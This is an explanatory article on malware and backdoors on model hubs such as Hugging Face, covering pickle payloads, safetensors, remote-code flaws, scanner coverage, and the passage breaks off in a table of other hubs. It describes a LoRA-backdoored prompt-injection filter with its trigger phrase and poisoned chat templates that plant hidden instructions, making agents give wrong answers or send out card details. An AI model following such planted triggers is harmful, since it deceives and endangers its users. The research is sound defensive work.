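# Malware scanning and backdoor detection on model hubs

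## What is a model hub, and what are people downloading from it?

A model hub is a website where anyone can publish trained AI models and anyone else can download them. The largest is Hugging Face, run by an American company of the same name; ModelScope is a Chinese counterpart. A download is a folder of files that consists mostly of numbers produced by training but may also contain programs. A hidden program can take over the computer that runs it, and the numbers can encode a behavior that stays dormant until a particular phrase appears in the input. Hubs scan uploads for hidden programs but do not test the numbers for hidden behavior.

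Each published model sits in a repository, a folder that keeps a history of its changes. Hugging Face had 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November 2026, according to a scan of all of them by Düzgün (2026) in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of how the site's models descend from one another, used a dataset of 1.86 million, so the count has grown by about three quarters since then. More than 18 million people and 200,000 companies use the platform, according to Huang (2026), chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who announced a $12.9 billion purchase of the company in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*. The deal has not closed, and Nvidia aims to complete it in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

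Publishing a model requires an account and one command, which creates a repository under the uploader's name and uploads the files to it. Hugging Face's *model sharing* guide also describes a web form that requires no code. The company scans every file for malware at each change. Owners can change the files after publishing, so two people who download the same model a week apart may get different files unless they request a specific version.

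### What a repository contains

Jumpr's *HF_compatibility_test* is a small repository with most of the usual parts. The weight file takes up 986 of its 1,010 kilobytes. The rest is a 594-byte configuration file, a 5-kilobyte descriptive page and three Python files totaling less than 12 kilobytes. In a large language model, the weights take up many gigabytes while the other files stay small.

The weights are the numbers learned in training that determine what a model outputs. They are arranged in large tables, called matrices, and the model multiplies its input by these matrices layer after layer. Serialization means writing an object such as a matrix from memory to a file, and deserialization means loading it back. Pickle is Python's own serialization format, and its files contain instructions that the loader executes. A file in the safetensors format holds only a description of the arrays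 and their raw numbers.

The configuration file records the shape of the network, such as the number of layers and the size of the vocabulary. According to Hugging Face's *Loading models*, the loading software builds a network of that shape filled with random numbers, then replaces those numbers with the model's weights. Many models that behave differently can therefore share the same configuration.

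A language model takes numbers as input, so a tokenizer first cuts the text into pieces called tokens and gives each one a number. The tokenizer files contain the vocabulary, the rules for joining characters into tokens, and a few special markers.

Chat models also need a chat template. A language model only continues a sequence of tokens, so the template turns a conversation into one by joining the messages into a single text, with markers to show who is speaking. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* compares two models that descend from the same Mistral-7B base but use different markers. One needs an opening and a closing marker around each user message, the other needs a label for each speaker, and either would perform drastically worse with the wrong markers. The template is itself a small program in a templating language, and it can add text that the chat window never shows. Düzgün found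 attackers using templates in this way. An attack can therefore be hidden in the template even when the weights are clean. GGUF, a format popular for running models on home computers, stores the template in the same file as the weights; other formats usually keep it in a separate file.

Some repositories include their own Python code because the standard software doesn't support their network's design. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading and running models, uses this code only if the user turns on an option called "trust_remote_code". Hugging Face advises doing so only for repositories that the user trusts and whose code the user has read.

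The last item is the model card, the page a visitor sees first. It should describe the model, its intended uses, its limitations and how it was trained. But the publisher writes the card, and someone who downloads the model has only the weights and no independent way to verify the training data, the training procedure or the authorship. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) assumes these conditions in its study of sabotaged adapters.

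### Base models, fine-tuning and adapters

Most people who publish on a hub can't train a large language model from scratch. Instead, they fine-tune a model that someone else has trained on a huge body of text, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples so that it can, for instance, chat in a certain style or sort e-mail. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* charts the family trees that result from repeated fine-tuning, with widely used models at the roots.

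Full fine-tuning changes every weight, so each variant is as large as the original. For GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, one copy takes 350 gigabytes. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper way, low-rank adaptation, which now dominates the sharing of fine-tuned language models. Its product is a LoRA adapter: a small file that does nothing alone and modifies a particular model when the two are loaded together. The model that an adapter modifies is its base model. (Some authors keep "base model" for a model that has had no fine-tuning at all. An adapter's base model has often had plenty; Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the most popular, is already a chat model.)

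The arithmetic is short. Take one weight matrix W with d rows and k columns. LoRA leaves W as it is and trains two thin matrices: B, with d rows and r columns, and A, with r rows and k columns. The number r is the adapter's rank, and it is much smaller than d or k. The product of B and A has the same shape as W, and this product is the weight update, the change that the adapter makes to the matrix:

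ΔW = BA

The product is scaled by α/r, where α is a constant that the adapter's maker chooses. For an input x, the base model computes Wx, and the adapted model computes Wx + ΔWx. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the update is zero until training changes B.

A matrix of 4096 by 4096 has 16.8 million numbers. A rank-16 adapter for it has 4096 × 16 numbers in B and as many in A, for a total of 131,072, which is 128 times fewer. Every row of ΔW is a mixture of the same 16 rows of A, so the adapter cannot make an arbitrary change to the matrix. Hu and colleagues guessed that fine-tuning seldom needs an arbitrary change, and on the four model families they tested, LoRA did about as well as full fine-tuning or better. On GPT-3, with rank 4 and only two kinds of matrix adapted, the file for each variant shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred variants then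 need 354 gigabytes of storage, including the base model, instead of 35 terabytes.

Hugging Face's *PEFT checkpoint format* describes three files in an adapter's repository: the adapter's weights, a configuration and a model card. The configuration gives the rank, the scaling constant, the layers that the adapter changes and, usually, the name of the base model. Loading software reads that name, fetches the base model and applies the adapter to it, so a user who asks for one repository may receive files from two publishers. An adapter file can also contain whole layers that were fully fine-tuned, alongside the thin matrices. A publisher can also add ΔW to W permanently and upload the sum as an ordinary model. The merged weights don't show which part is the update, so an inspector who wants to recover it must subtract the original base model's weights.

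Hugging Face hosts hundreds of thousands of adapters, according to *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026). Some are unusable. When collecting adapters for a single base model, the paper excluded some whose matrices did not fit the model they named, or whose weights included values that were not numbers. The best statistics come from *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (Kliukovkin, 2026), which examined the configurations of 7,051 LoRA adapters for seven popular base models on 24 November 2026. The median rank was 16, and about 93% of the adapters had a rank of 8, 16, 32 or 64. Three quarters changed all seven of the main matrices in each block of the network. For a base model with 8 billion weights, the median file was 160 mebibytes, roughly a hundredth of the size of the model in the usual 16-bit form. The most popular 1% of adapters received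 30% of the downloads. Ten authors had made nearly a third of the sample, so these figures partly reflect the habits of a few prolific uploaders.

### Two different things called a backdoor

Reports on model hubs use the word "backdoor" for two things that have little in common beyond an attacker and a download.

A code-execution payload is code hidden in an uploaded file that runs on the computer of anyone who loads the file. Suppose a hobbyist downloads a chat model to use at home, and opening the file starts a concealed program. The attacker can immediately read the hobbyist's documents and saved passwords. The attack doesn't depend on the model's answers, which may be excellent. In a similar real case, Düzgün found a Windows remote access trojan, a program that lets a stranger operate the computer from afar, at the end of two chat-model files, although the victim also had to paste in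 a command to start it.

A weight backdoor is a hidden behavior stored in a model's weights that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which can be a word, phrase or other condition. Lelle built one into a filter that a careful developer might download to block prompt injection, which is text written to make a language model disregard its operator's instructions. The filter, a rank-16 adapter on a small Qwen model, labeled each incoming message INJECTION or BENIGN. Lelle added 25 hostile messages to the 546 ordinary training examples. Each hostile message began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" and was labeled BENIGN. The backdoored filter was right on 95.7% of 116 test messages, the same as a filter trained without the sabotage. When the 60 hostile test messages began with that phrase, the backdoored filter labeled all of them BENIGN.

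A company that put this filter in front of its customer-service assistant would notice nothing wrong. Loading the adapter runs no foreign code, so the company's computers would stay clean, and the filter would do well on any ordinary test. The harm would come when someone who knew the phrase sent it, perhaps months later, and would affect both the company and the customers whose data the assistant could reach.

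A file scanner checks an uploaded file for malicious code but doesn't evaluate the model's behavior. A weights-only detector examines the weights of a model or adapter without running any text through it. A behavioral test runs the model on chosen inputs and evaluates its outputs or output probabilities.

### Measuring a detector's errors

All of these tools miss some bad items and flag some clean ones. A detector's true positive rate is the share of bad items it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean items it flags.

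Many detectors give each item a score and leave the user to choose a threshold. For example, a detector might score seven adapters. The three with a backdoor score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the four clean ones score 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With the threshold at 0.5, the detector flags two of the three bad adapters and one of the four clean ones, for a true positive rate of 67% and a false positive rate of 25%. At 0.85 there are no false alarms, but the detector catches only one of the three bad adapters. At 0.35 it catches all three, and the false positive rate is still 25%.

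Both rates change with the threshold, so researchers often report a single figure that does not depend on it. The AUC (area under the curve) is the area under a plot of the true positive rate against the false positive rate. It equals the chance that a detector scores a random bad item above a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. The seven adapters make twelve pairs of one bad and one clean adapter. The detector misranks two of these pairs, because the clean adapter with 0.8 scores above the bad ones with 0.7 and 0.4. It ranks the other ten correctly, so its AUC is 10/12, or 0.83.

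A false positive rate is the share of clean adapters that a detector flags, but people easily misread it as the share of alarms that are false. If 10 of 10,000 adapters have a backdoor, a detector that catches all ten with a 1% false positive rate will also flag about 100 clean adapters, so about 100 of its 110 alarms will be false.

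## How can loading a model run code, and what does safetensors prevent?

A pickle file contains instructions that the loader follows to rebuild the model, but anyone who writes such a file can add instructions unrelated to the model.

### The pickle virtual machine

A small interpreter in Python, called the pickle virtual machine, reads these instructions, or opcodes, in order. It keeps intermediate results on a stack, where items are added and removed at the top. Some opcodes put a number or a piece of text on the stack, and others gather items into a list or a table. The opcode STOP ends the run, and the top item becomes the loaded object. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* shows a file that holds a single sentence and has five opcodes. One opcode contains the sentence, and the other four give the format version, give the length of the data, keep the sentence for reuse, and end the run.

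Text and numbers alone can't rebuild every Python object, so pickle also has opcodes that import a function or class by name, from Python itself or any installed package, and opcodes that call it with arguments from the file. Benign files use these opcodes too, as Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *PickleBall*. A class can define a `__reduce__` method, which runs when someone saves the object and returns a function and its arguments. Pickle writes both into the file, and the loader later calls the function to rebuild the object. In their sample, the models for sentence_transformers, a popular text library, used five different imports and called two of them.

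Hugging Face's guide also shows a harmless file that does something its user did not ask for. It starts as a file with one sentence, "my friend needs to know this". A few added opcodes at the front make it print a message on loading. Leaving out the bookkeeping opcodes, the run goes like this:

| Opcode | What the loader does | Stack afterwards, top item last |
|---|---|---|
| GLOBAL | imports `exec`, a Python function that runs a piece of text as a program | `exec` |
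| MARK | puts down a marker where the arguments begin | `exec`, marker |
| UNICODE | adds a text from the file, a one-line program that prints a message | `exec`, marker, text |
| TUPLE | bundles everything above the marker into a set of arguments | `exec`, arguments |
| REDUCE | calls `exec` with the arguments, and the message appears on the screen | empty result |
| SHORT_BINUNICODE | adds the original sentence | empty result, sentence |
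| STOP | returns the top item | |

The user's program still receives the expected sentence, and the message on the screen is the only sign that anything else happened. A malicious program would print nothing. A pickle file can't define new functions and can only name ones that already exist on the machine, but this limit offers no protection because one of them is `exec`, which runs any program passed to it.

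*DITTO* (Qin, Li et al., 2026) sorts the sensitive opcodes into imports (such as GLOBAL), invocations (such as REDUCE) and alterations, which change an existing object, for instance by adding an entry to a table. Usually the table belongs to the model, but a file can also import one of Python's own tables and change that. One such table is a registry of numeric codes that stand for functions, which lets a file give a short code instead of a full name. Qin and colleagues found that a file can rewrite this registry and then import a dangerous function by its code, without naming the function as an import.

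A model file is often an archive, such as a ZIP file, that contains one or more pickle streams. The loading software finds the streams and runs them. The file's extension therefore doesn't reliably indicate whether loading it involves pickle.

### Restricted loading and its cost

One remedy keeps pickle but limits what a file may import. PyTorch, the main library for building neural networks, has a weights-only mode that permits only a short list of functions and classes. A file that needs anything else fails to load unless the user extends the list. This mode has been the default since version 2.6.

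The list also blocks legitimate models that need other imports. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 of the most popular repositories that offered only pickle files. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one model needed a forbidden import. There were only 36 such imports in all, many of them from major libraries such as NumPy. Some developers turn the protection off in response. The text-processing library flair does this in its own loading function, so its users lose the protection without choosing to.

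PickleBall, the tool that Kellas and colleagues built, makes a separate list for each library by analyzing the library's source code. The analysis starts from the class of model that the user expects to load:

1. If the class defines `__reduce__`, PickleBall permits the file to import and call the function that this method returns, and then examines the types of the function's arguments.
2. If it does not, PickleBall permits the import of the class itself, and then examines its subclasses and the types of its attributes.
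3. PickleBall repeats this until it has no unexamined classes left. The median library took 14 seconds.

PickleBall's analysis produces a list of permitted imports and a list of permitted calls. Across the 16 libraries in the study, the import lists had between 767 and 1,816 entries and the call lists had between 61 and 64. Python lets programs attach new attributes to an object at any time, so the analysis can miss something that a benign model needs. PickleBall therefore replaces a forbidden import with a dummy object and raises an error only if the program later tries to use the dummy. Twelve flair models loaded even though some of their imports were missing from the list, because those imports were never used.

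Kellas and colleagues tested both loaders on 84 malicious and 252 benign models. Neither loader let a malicious model run its code. The weights-only mode blocked 95 benign models, which were all the models from four of the 16 libraries. PickleBall blocked 51, including 36 from a single image-recognition library, YOLOv11, where files sometimes refer to a class by a shorter name than the one on PickleBall's list. Qin and colleagues note that these models also rely on functions that can do harm, such as `getattr`, which fetches any part of an object by name. A more permissive list would therefore carry some risk.

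These failure rates, 38% and 20%, probably overstate how often an average user would have trouble, because the sample concentrated on libraries with their own model classes. For the weights-only mode, the 15.4% figure for popular pickle repositories is a better guide. The perfect record against malicious files covers only 84 files, all of which relied on functions that no benign model in the study needed. An attacker could try to assemble something harmful from permitted functions. Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack but could not rule one out. They also put weight backdoors outside the scope of their tool, which controls the instructions in a file but does not check the values of the weights.

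### The safetensors format

The other remedy is a format without instructions. Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022. A file in this format has three parts: the length of a header, the header, and the numbers. The header is a text in JSON, a common notation for structured data, and gives each array's name, number type, shape and position. The source code of the loader, *safetensors/tensor.rs* on docs.rs, contains a complete example of 84 bytes:

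| Bytes | Content | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | the number 60 | the header is 60 bytes long |
| 8–67 | `{"test":{"dtype":"I32","shape":[2,2],"data_offsets":[0,16]}}` | an array named "test" holds 32-bit integers in 2 rows and 2 columns, and takes up the first 16 bytes of the data |
| 68–83 | sixteen zero bytes | four integers of 4 bytes each, all equal to zero |

The positions are relative to the start of the data, not the start of the file. The header may also contain free-text notes. A LoRA adapter has the same structure, with an entry for each of its thin matrices.

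To load a safetensors file, the software reads the header's length, parses and checks the header, and returns the byte ranges it describes. The header has no field for a function to call, and the loader has no step that would call one.

The loader rejects a file if the header is longer than 100,000,000 bytes, runs past the end of the file, or contains invalid text or invalid JSON. It then checks the arrays in order of position. Each must begin exactly where the previous one ended, which rules out gaps and overlaps. Each array's length in bytes must match its shape and number type, and the loader also rejects shapes so large that calculating the array's size overflows. The last array must end where the file ends, so nobody can append data. The written specification, *Crate safetensors* on docs.rs, also requires the header to start with an opening brace, but the developers have disabled that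 check in the code.

Some of these checks exist because of a security audit that Hugging Face, the research group EleutherAI and the company Stability AI commissioned from the security firm Trail of Bits. Two consultants spent a week on it in March 2023. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) reported ten problems. Three were of medium severity, three were low and none were high. The other four were informational or impossible to rate.

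The most notable problem was that the loader ignored extra bytes at the end of a file. An attacker could append a second model in another format, and two programs would then load different models from the same file. The auditors demonstrated the trick with their own report, which was both a valid PDF and a valid ZIP archive of sample files. The loader now refuses files with trailing bytes.

Another problem was headers that list the same name twice. Hugging Face's loader rejects them, but other JSON software silently keeps either the first entry or the last, so two independent loaders could again read different models from one file. Hugging Face responded by improving the documentation. The auditors counted nine of the ten problems as resolved. The tenth, allowing arrays with no elements, had to remain because PyTorch produces them. The auditors also recommended replacing JSON with a stricter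 notation in the next version of the format, but the specification still uses JSON.

EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reported that the auditors had found no critical flaw leading to code execution. Based on that result, the sponsors planned for the transformers library to install safetensors automatically and later save models in it by default. On April 8, 2026, the format moved to the PyTorch Foundation, an industry body that hosts open-source AI projects, according to the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026). Pickle files remain in circulation, however, and publishers who convert a model to safetensors often leave the old pickle file next to the new one.

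### What the guarantee covers

Loading a safetensors file runs no code from that file, provided the loader has no exploitable bug. An audit makes such a bug less likely but cannot rule it out.

The safetensors guarantee doesn't cover how the numbers in a file make the model behave. The loader also accepts infinities and the special value "not a number", which Hugging Face documented after Dahlgren and colleagues pointed it out. Lelle's sabotaged prompt-injection filter would pass every check that a clean filter passes, since both consist of arrays of the right length.

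Converting a model from pickle to safetensors leaves out any code-execution payload but copies the weights, so a backdoor in the weights survives. The auditors found that Hugging Face's conversion script loaded the pickle file without restrictions, so a malicious file could run its code on the machine doing the conversion. Hugging Face added a warning and a request for confirmation.

### What else in a repository can run code

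A repository with safe weight files can still contain Python code. Once the user turns on `trust_remote_code`, that code can do anything the user's account can do, whatever the format of the weights. The setting also protects users only if the library checks it at the right moment, and in 2026 researchers found several cases where this check went wrong.

The clearest cases were in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio, which has about seven million downloads a month. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) traced them to one design mistake. The library looked for custom code while downloading the repository, and stopped if the user had not allowed it. It then read the configuration again from disk, worked out which code file to import, and imported it without a second check. An attacker could therefore run code without the user's permission if the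 second step found code that the first had missed.

This could happen in several ways. The two steps used different rules to recognize custom code, so a file with a particular name escaped the check and still ran. The download step also fetched the configuration and the remaining files in separate requests about 0.3 seconds apart. If the owner changed the repository between those requests, the library checked the old version but imported the new one. Nobody can time such a change for a single victim, but the owner of a popular repository could repeat it and catch some downloads. In another group of flaws, the code came from a second repository that the check did not examine, or the model was already on the user's disk and the check never ran. OSV's *CVE-2026-44513*, which covers that group, confirms that it affected users who had left the switch off. Version 0.38.0 of diffusers moves the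 check to the point where the library loads the code.

The transformers library had related flaws. *CVE-2026-4372 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes how one field in the configuration file could make the standard loading command fetch code from an attacker's repository and run it. Underhill (2026), in *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution*, adds that this worked only on machines with the optional kernels package. Version 5.3.0 fixed the flaw. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-45946* (2026) describes a flaw in version 5.2.0 that affected one type of image model. A value in the downloaded configuration file overrode the user's setting, so the publisher could turn on the switch that the user had left off.

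Zaban and Shani found another problem in transformers that affects even careful users. A user may read a repository's code, approve it and turn the switch on, but in some cases the library then fetches the newest version of the code instead of the one it started with, and runs it after printing a warning. Requesting a specific version of the repository and its code avoids this.

Other model formats also carry risks, and a safe file offers no protection if the software opens a different file. Keras, another neural network library, has a Lambda layer, which runs an arbitrary Python function supplied by the model's author. Kellas and colleagues list H5, which Keras uses, and PyTorch's TorchScript among the formats that allow executable content during loading.

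GGUF is closer to safetensors. Düzgün describes a GGUF file as a header and a table of metadata, followed by a table of the arrays, some padding, and the weights. As with safetensors, the loader reads numbers from stated positions. The safetensors loader rejects a file with extra bytes after the last array, but GGUF loaders ignore those bytes, so an attacker can store a whole program in them. The program runs only if something else starts it.

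The metadata table also holds the chat template, which runs every time someone uses the model. Templates are written in a language called Jinja2, and the loading software is supposed to restrict them to assembling text. In 2024 the package llama-cpp-python turned out to lack this restriction, so a template could run arbitrary Python code on the user's machine. The developers fixed the bug by running templates in a sandbox, a restricted environment that prevents this.

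### Poisoned chat templates

A sandbox doesn't stop a template from writing the text that the model reads, since that is the template's normal function. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) showed that control over this text is enough for an attack with a hidden trigger. The attacker downloads a legitimate GGUF model, adds fewer than ten lines to its template and uploads the result. The weights stay the same, and no foreign code reaches the user's system.

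For a conversation m, let T(m) be the text that the original template produces. The attacker chooses a trigger phrase τ and an instruction π, and the altered template T′ works as follows:

T′(m) = π followed by T(m), if the user's latest message contains τ

T′(m) = T(m), otherwise

Without the trigger phrase, the model's input is exactly the same as before, so no test of its answers can reveal a difference. When a user types the phrase, the model receives the attacker's instruction as a system message, which normally carries the operator's instructions. The user doesn't see this instruction and can trigger it unknowingly, because an attacker can choose a phrase that people are likely to type anyway.

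The researchers tested this on 18 models from seven families, with 1 billion to 72 billion weights. In the first experiment, the models answered factual questions. The trigger phrase was "please answer precisely", and the hidden instruction told the model to give plausible but wrong answers. To separate the effects of the template and the phrase, the researchers tested the clean and altered templates with and without the phrase, using 500 questions for each combination. Average accuracy was 89.6% with the clean template and no phrase. The phrase alone or the altered template alone changed accuracy by less than two percentage points on average, but together they reduced it to 14.8%. The wrong answers sounded plausible. For example, when asked what Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become, one model said a doctor instead of a priest.

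In the second experiment, the models were instructed to include a web address chosen by the attacker. They never did so without the trigger. With the trigger, they complied 90% of the time when the address was to appear openly, 81% when it was to go in text that a web page does not display, and 67% when they had to encode it first. Three of the models were also run on four programs that use GGUF files, and the success rates differed by less than five percentage points on average.

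The consequences are worse when a model acts as an agent, using tools such as a browser. Fogel and colleagues gave a shopping agent a poisoned model that was triggered by a payment form. In all four trials with a form, the agent sent the buyer's name, address and card details to the researchers' server, then completed the purchase as usual. In three trials without a form, it sent nothing. On AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks, two models carried out the attacker's goal in 61% and 69% of cases, and a third did so in 19%. The third model's rate was lower because it often ran out of space while reasoning or attended only to the user's task, not because it deliberately refused.

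Defenses against prompt injection did little, because they check messages and documents for hostile text, while this text arrives in the system message. On a second set of tasks, one defense cut the success rate from 83% to 36% but left the agent unable to do any of its ordinary work. The researchers observed that models that follow instructions more faithfully were easier to exploit. They didn't establish a causal link, though one would make sense because the attack is an instruction.

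They also uploaded several poisoned models to Hugging Face and later removed them. The completed scan of the one they documented showed no warning. They reported the problem to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, a popular program for running models at home, but neither had committed to a fix when the paper appeared. Safetensors models are also exposed, since they come with templates.

Unlike weights, a template is readable text, so a hub could inspect it. Fogel and colleagues suggest looking for templates that go through the messages, compare the user's words with a fixed phrase, and add a system message if they match. This rule would have caught the two files they tried it on, but an attacker could encode the phrase or spread the logic over several places to avoid detection.

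Comparing the template with the original publisher's version is harder to evade, because any added lines show up as a difference. But many organizations change templates for good reasons, so a hub that flagged every change would raise many false alarms. The comparison is more practical for an individual user, who can restore the original template and keep the weights if they find an unexplained difference. Restoring the template wouldn't help against a backdoor in the weights themselves.

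## What do Hugging Face and other hubs check today?

Hugging Face runs uploads through several scanners and shows most of the results next to the files. Five checks look for malicious code, and a sixth looks for passwords accidentally left in files. The newest check, which began in October 2025, looks files up in a database of known malware. In July 2026 it was the only check without a page in Hugging Face's security documentation, which includes *Malware Scanning*.

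Suppose someone publishes a LoRA adapter with a configuration, a model card, and the weights in both safetensors and pickle files. The upload creates a commit, a recorded change to the repository, and the commit triggers most of the checks.

### The scanners

ClamAV, a free antivirus program from Cisco, scans every file at each commit for signatures, which are patterns typical of known malware. The warning on Hugging Face's pickle scanning page that ClamAV doesn't cover pickle exploits is out of date. Cisco, which now also scans Hugging Face's public files, has added detection of dangerous instructions in common model files such as .pt and .pkl.

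The second check applies only to pickle files. It uses PickleScan, an open-source tool that Hugging Face built with Microsoft, according to JFrog (2025). PickleScan reads the opcodes without executing them and extracts the name of every function and class the file would import. It then compares these names with a list of safe imports and a list of dangerous ones. In the example file from the previous section, it would find `exec`. The website shows the names next to the file and highlights suspicious ones. Hugging Face maintains the lists on a "best-effort" basis and warns that the scan is not foolproof.

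PickleScan's result also depends on the file's name. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) tested this by uploading one malicious pickle file to Hugging Face under several names. Hugging Face flagged the file when its name ended in .pkl, .pt, .h5 or .onnx, but reported "not a pickle" when it ended in .json, .skops or .keras.

Guardian, a scanner from the security company Protect AI, covers more formats. Hugging Face added it in October 2024 for all public model repositories. Guardian compares each file with a catalog of threat types, such as archives that can write to the user's file system during loading. It treats any ability to run code as a risk, even if the code looks harmless, because attackers can disguise a payload. A flag therefore often means only that a file could do harm. According to Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned*, Guardian had scanned 4.47 million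 model versions in 1.41 million repositories by April 1, 2025, and found 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models.

JFrog, a company that sells software security tools, joined in March 2025. Its scanner extracts any code in a model, translates it back into readable form and examines what it does. JFrog designed the scanner to distinguish harmless uses of a function such as `getattr` from malicious ones. A model may use `getattr` to fetch one of its own functions, while an attacker may use it to fetch `os.system`, which runs commands on the computer. A scanner that checks only names treats both uses alike. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* lists nine model types, including PyTorch, pickle and GGUF but not safetensors. By that list, the scanner would analyze only the pickle copy of the adapter.

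The newest check uses VirusTotal, a service that analyzes files for malware and keeps the results. When someone opens a repository or file page, Hugging Face looks up each file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the contents change, without sending the file itself. If VirusTotal has already analyzed an identical file, the page shows whether it was clean or malicious, and an unsafe result links to a public report (VirusTotal, 2025). *Hugging Face and VirusTotal collaborate to strengthen AI security* (xcid and bquintero, 2025) explains the system this way, but also describes it as continuous scanning of more than 2.2 million repositories. The lookup gives no verdict on a file that VirusTotal hasn't analyzed. This will usually be the case for a newly trained adapter, because it contains new numbers and so has a new hash.

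The last check protects the publisher by searching each upload for secrets such as passwords and access keys. A program called TruffleHog runs the search and tests whether the secrets work by contacting the services they belong to. If one works, Hugging Face e-mails the owner, according to Hugging Face's *Secrets Scanning*. The e-mail does not remove the secret from the file. In *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets*, Ayrey reports finding 221,303 working credentials in 6,003 public datasets on the site.

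### What the labels mean

Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* mentions only two badges, "ok" and "infected". The display has since become more detailed: each scanner has its own result, and the file gets an overall label, which is the most severe of these results. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* shows how this works in practice. With Hugging Face's permission, the researchers uploaded harmless models as well as working exploits for flaws they had found in Keras and in Skops, a format for sharing models made with the scikit-learn library. The exploits had been public for several weeks. Five of the results were:

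| Uploaded file | PickleScan | ClamAV | Protect AI | JFrog | Overall label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keras model with no custom code | not a pickle | no issue | no issue | no issue | Safe |
| Keras model with a harmless Lambda layer | not a pickle | no issue | suspicious | unsafe | Unsafe |
| First Keras exploit | not a pickle | no issue | unsafe | no issue | Unsafe |
| Second Keras exploit | not a pickle | no issue | suspicious | queued | none |
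| Skops exploit | not a pickle | no issue | no issue | not a model | Safe |

Taking the most severe result means that a model is flagged even if only one scanner detects a problem, as with the first Keras exploit, but also that one false alarm can label a harmless model "Unsafe". The last row is more worrying, because the overall label was "Safe" even though none of the scanners supported the Skops format. A visitor can't tell from that label whether the scanners examined a file and found nothing or couldn't examine it. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* recommends a more neutral label for files that a scanner does not support.

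The import scan labels pickle files "safe", "caution" or "unsafe". Since PickleScan has a list of safe imports and a list of dangerous ones, "caution" probably covers imports on neither list. Qin and colleagues collected the labels of pickle files in repositories that were created between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. Of the 8,859 files with a valid result, 5,840 were "safe", 2,998 were "caution" and 21 were "unsafe".

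A label that applies to a third of the files gives users little to act on. In March 2025, JFrog made a similar complaint about the label "suspicious", which was then on more than 28,000 models, including a legitimate one with three million downloads a month. JFrog argued that people had learned to ignore the label. The company was promoting a competing scanner, but the figures from Qin and colleagues support its complaint.

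### Warnings and blocking

An "unsafe" label doesn't stop anyone from downloading the file. Hugging Face says it warns visitors to the repository and advises the owner to remove the suspicious file. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that in most cases Hugging Face leaves a flagged model on the site and users download it at their own risk. In the sample of Qin and colleagues, the most popular repository with an "unsafe" pickle file had about 600,000 downloads a month. That file and the other 20 were false alarms, but a malicious file with the same label would have been just as easy to download.

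The warning is also easy to miss. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes it as a little tag next to the file. People who download a model with a line of code may never open the page that shows the warning.

Some companies sell products that can block models. Protect AI offers blocking to Guardian customers. JFrog sells a proxy, a server between a company's computers and the hub, that blocks models classified as dangerous. Cisco Secure Access customers can set similar rules.

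Many users nevertheless find the scanning reassuring. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* also reports a survey of 53 people with experience in sharing or loading models, and 39 said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub with scanners, such as Hugging Face. The sample was small and came from social media and personal contacts, so the exact share is unreliable.

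Hugging Face removes some models under its content policy, which is separate from its file scans. The policy prohibits models designed to gain unauthorized access to computers or to write malicious code. In early October 2026, the company took down a model that its maker had advertised for cyberattacks. Others with similar descriptions stayed online, and the company did not explain the difference to Stokel-Walker (2026), who reported this in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. These models are dangerous because of what their users can do with them, whereas a backdoor in a model's weights endangers the model's own users and would not be mentioned in its description.

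### Speed and missing results

ClamAV can take up to a few minutes to scan files after a commit. Guardian also starts when the files arrive, but Hugging Face already had more than a million model repositories when it introduced Guardian, and mcpotato and sean-pai warned in *Hugging Face Teams Up with Protect AI* that it could take some time to catch up. JFrog's scanner runs every few hours. Protect AI reports a response time of 7.94 milliseconds, but this is presumably the time to return a stored result, since reading a file of several gigabytes takes much longer.

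The scans begin only after the upload, so a malicious model can run on someone's computer before any scanner flags it, as *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) points out. The same can happen after each new commit to an existing repository.

A file without a badge may be waiting for a scan or being scanned, or its scan may have failed. The page doesn't show which. In the test with the Keras exploits, JFrog's result for one file stayed at "queued", and uploading the file again did not help. Without that result, Hugging Face never calculated an overall label.

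Missing results are fairly common. Qin and colleagues began with 10,125 files whose extensions suggested they might contain pickle data, and 1,266 had no valid result. The researchers checked these files themselves and found that 685 used pickle, 580 did not, and one was inaccessible. About 7% of the pickle-based files in their sample therefore had no valid result. The most popular of these came from IBM's Granite team and had 2.6 million downloads a month.

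### Other hubs

*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* compared the official documentation of five platforms, and *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* did the same for a partly different group. In both comparisons, Hugging Face was the only one to document automated scanning. The other main platforms rely on different protections:

| Hub | Documented automated scanning | Other protection |
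|---|---|---|
| ModelScope | none | a warning about custom code, shown after the download |
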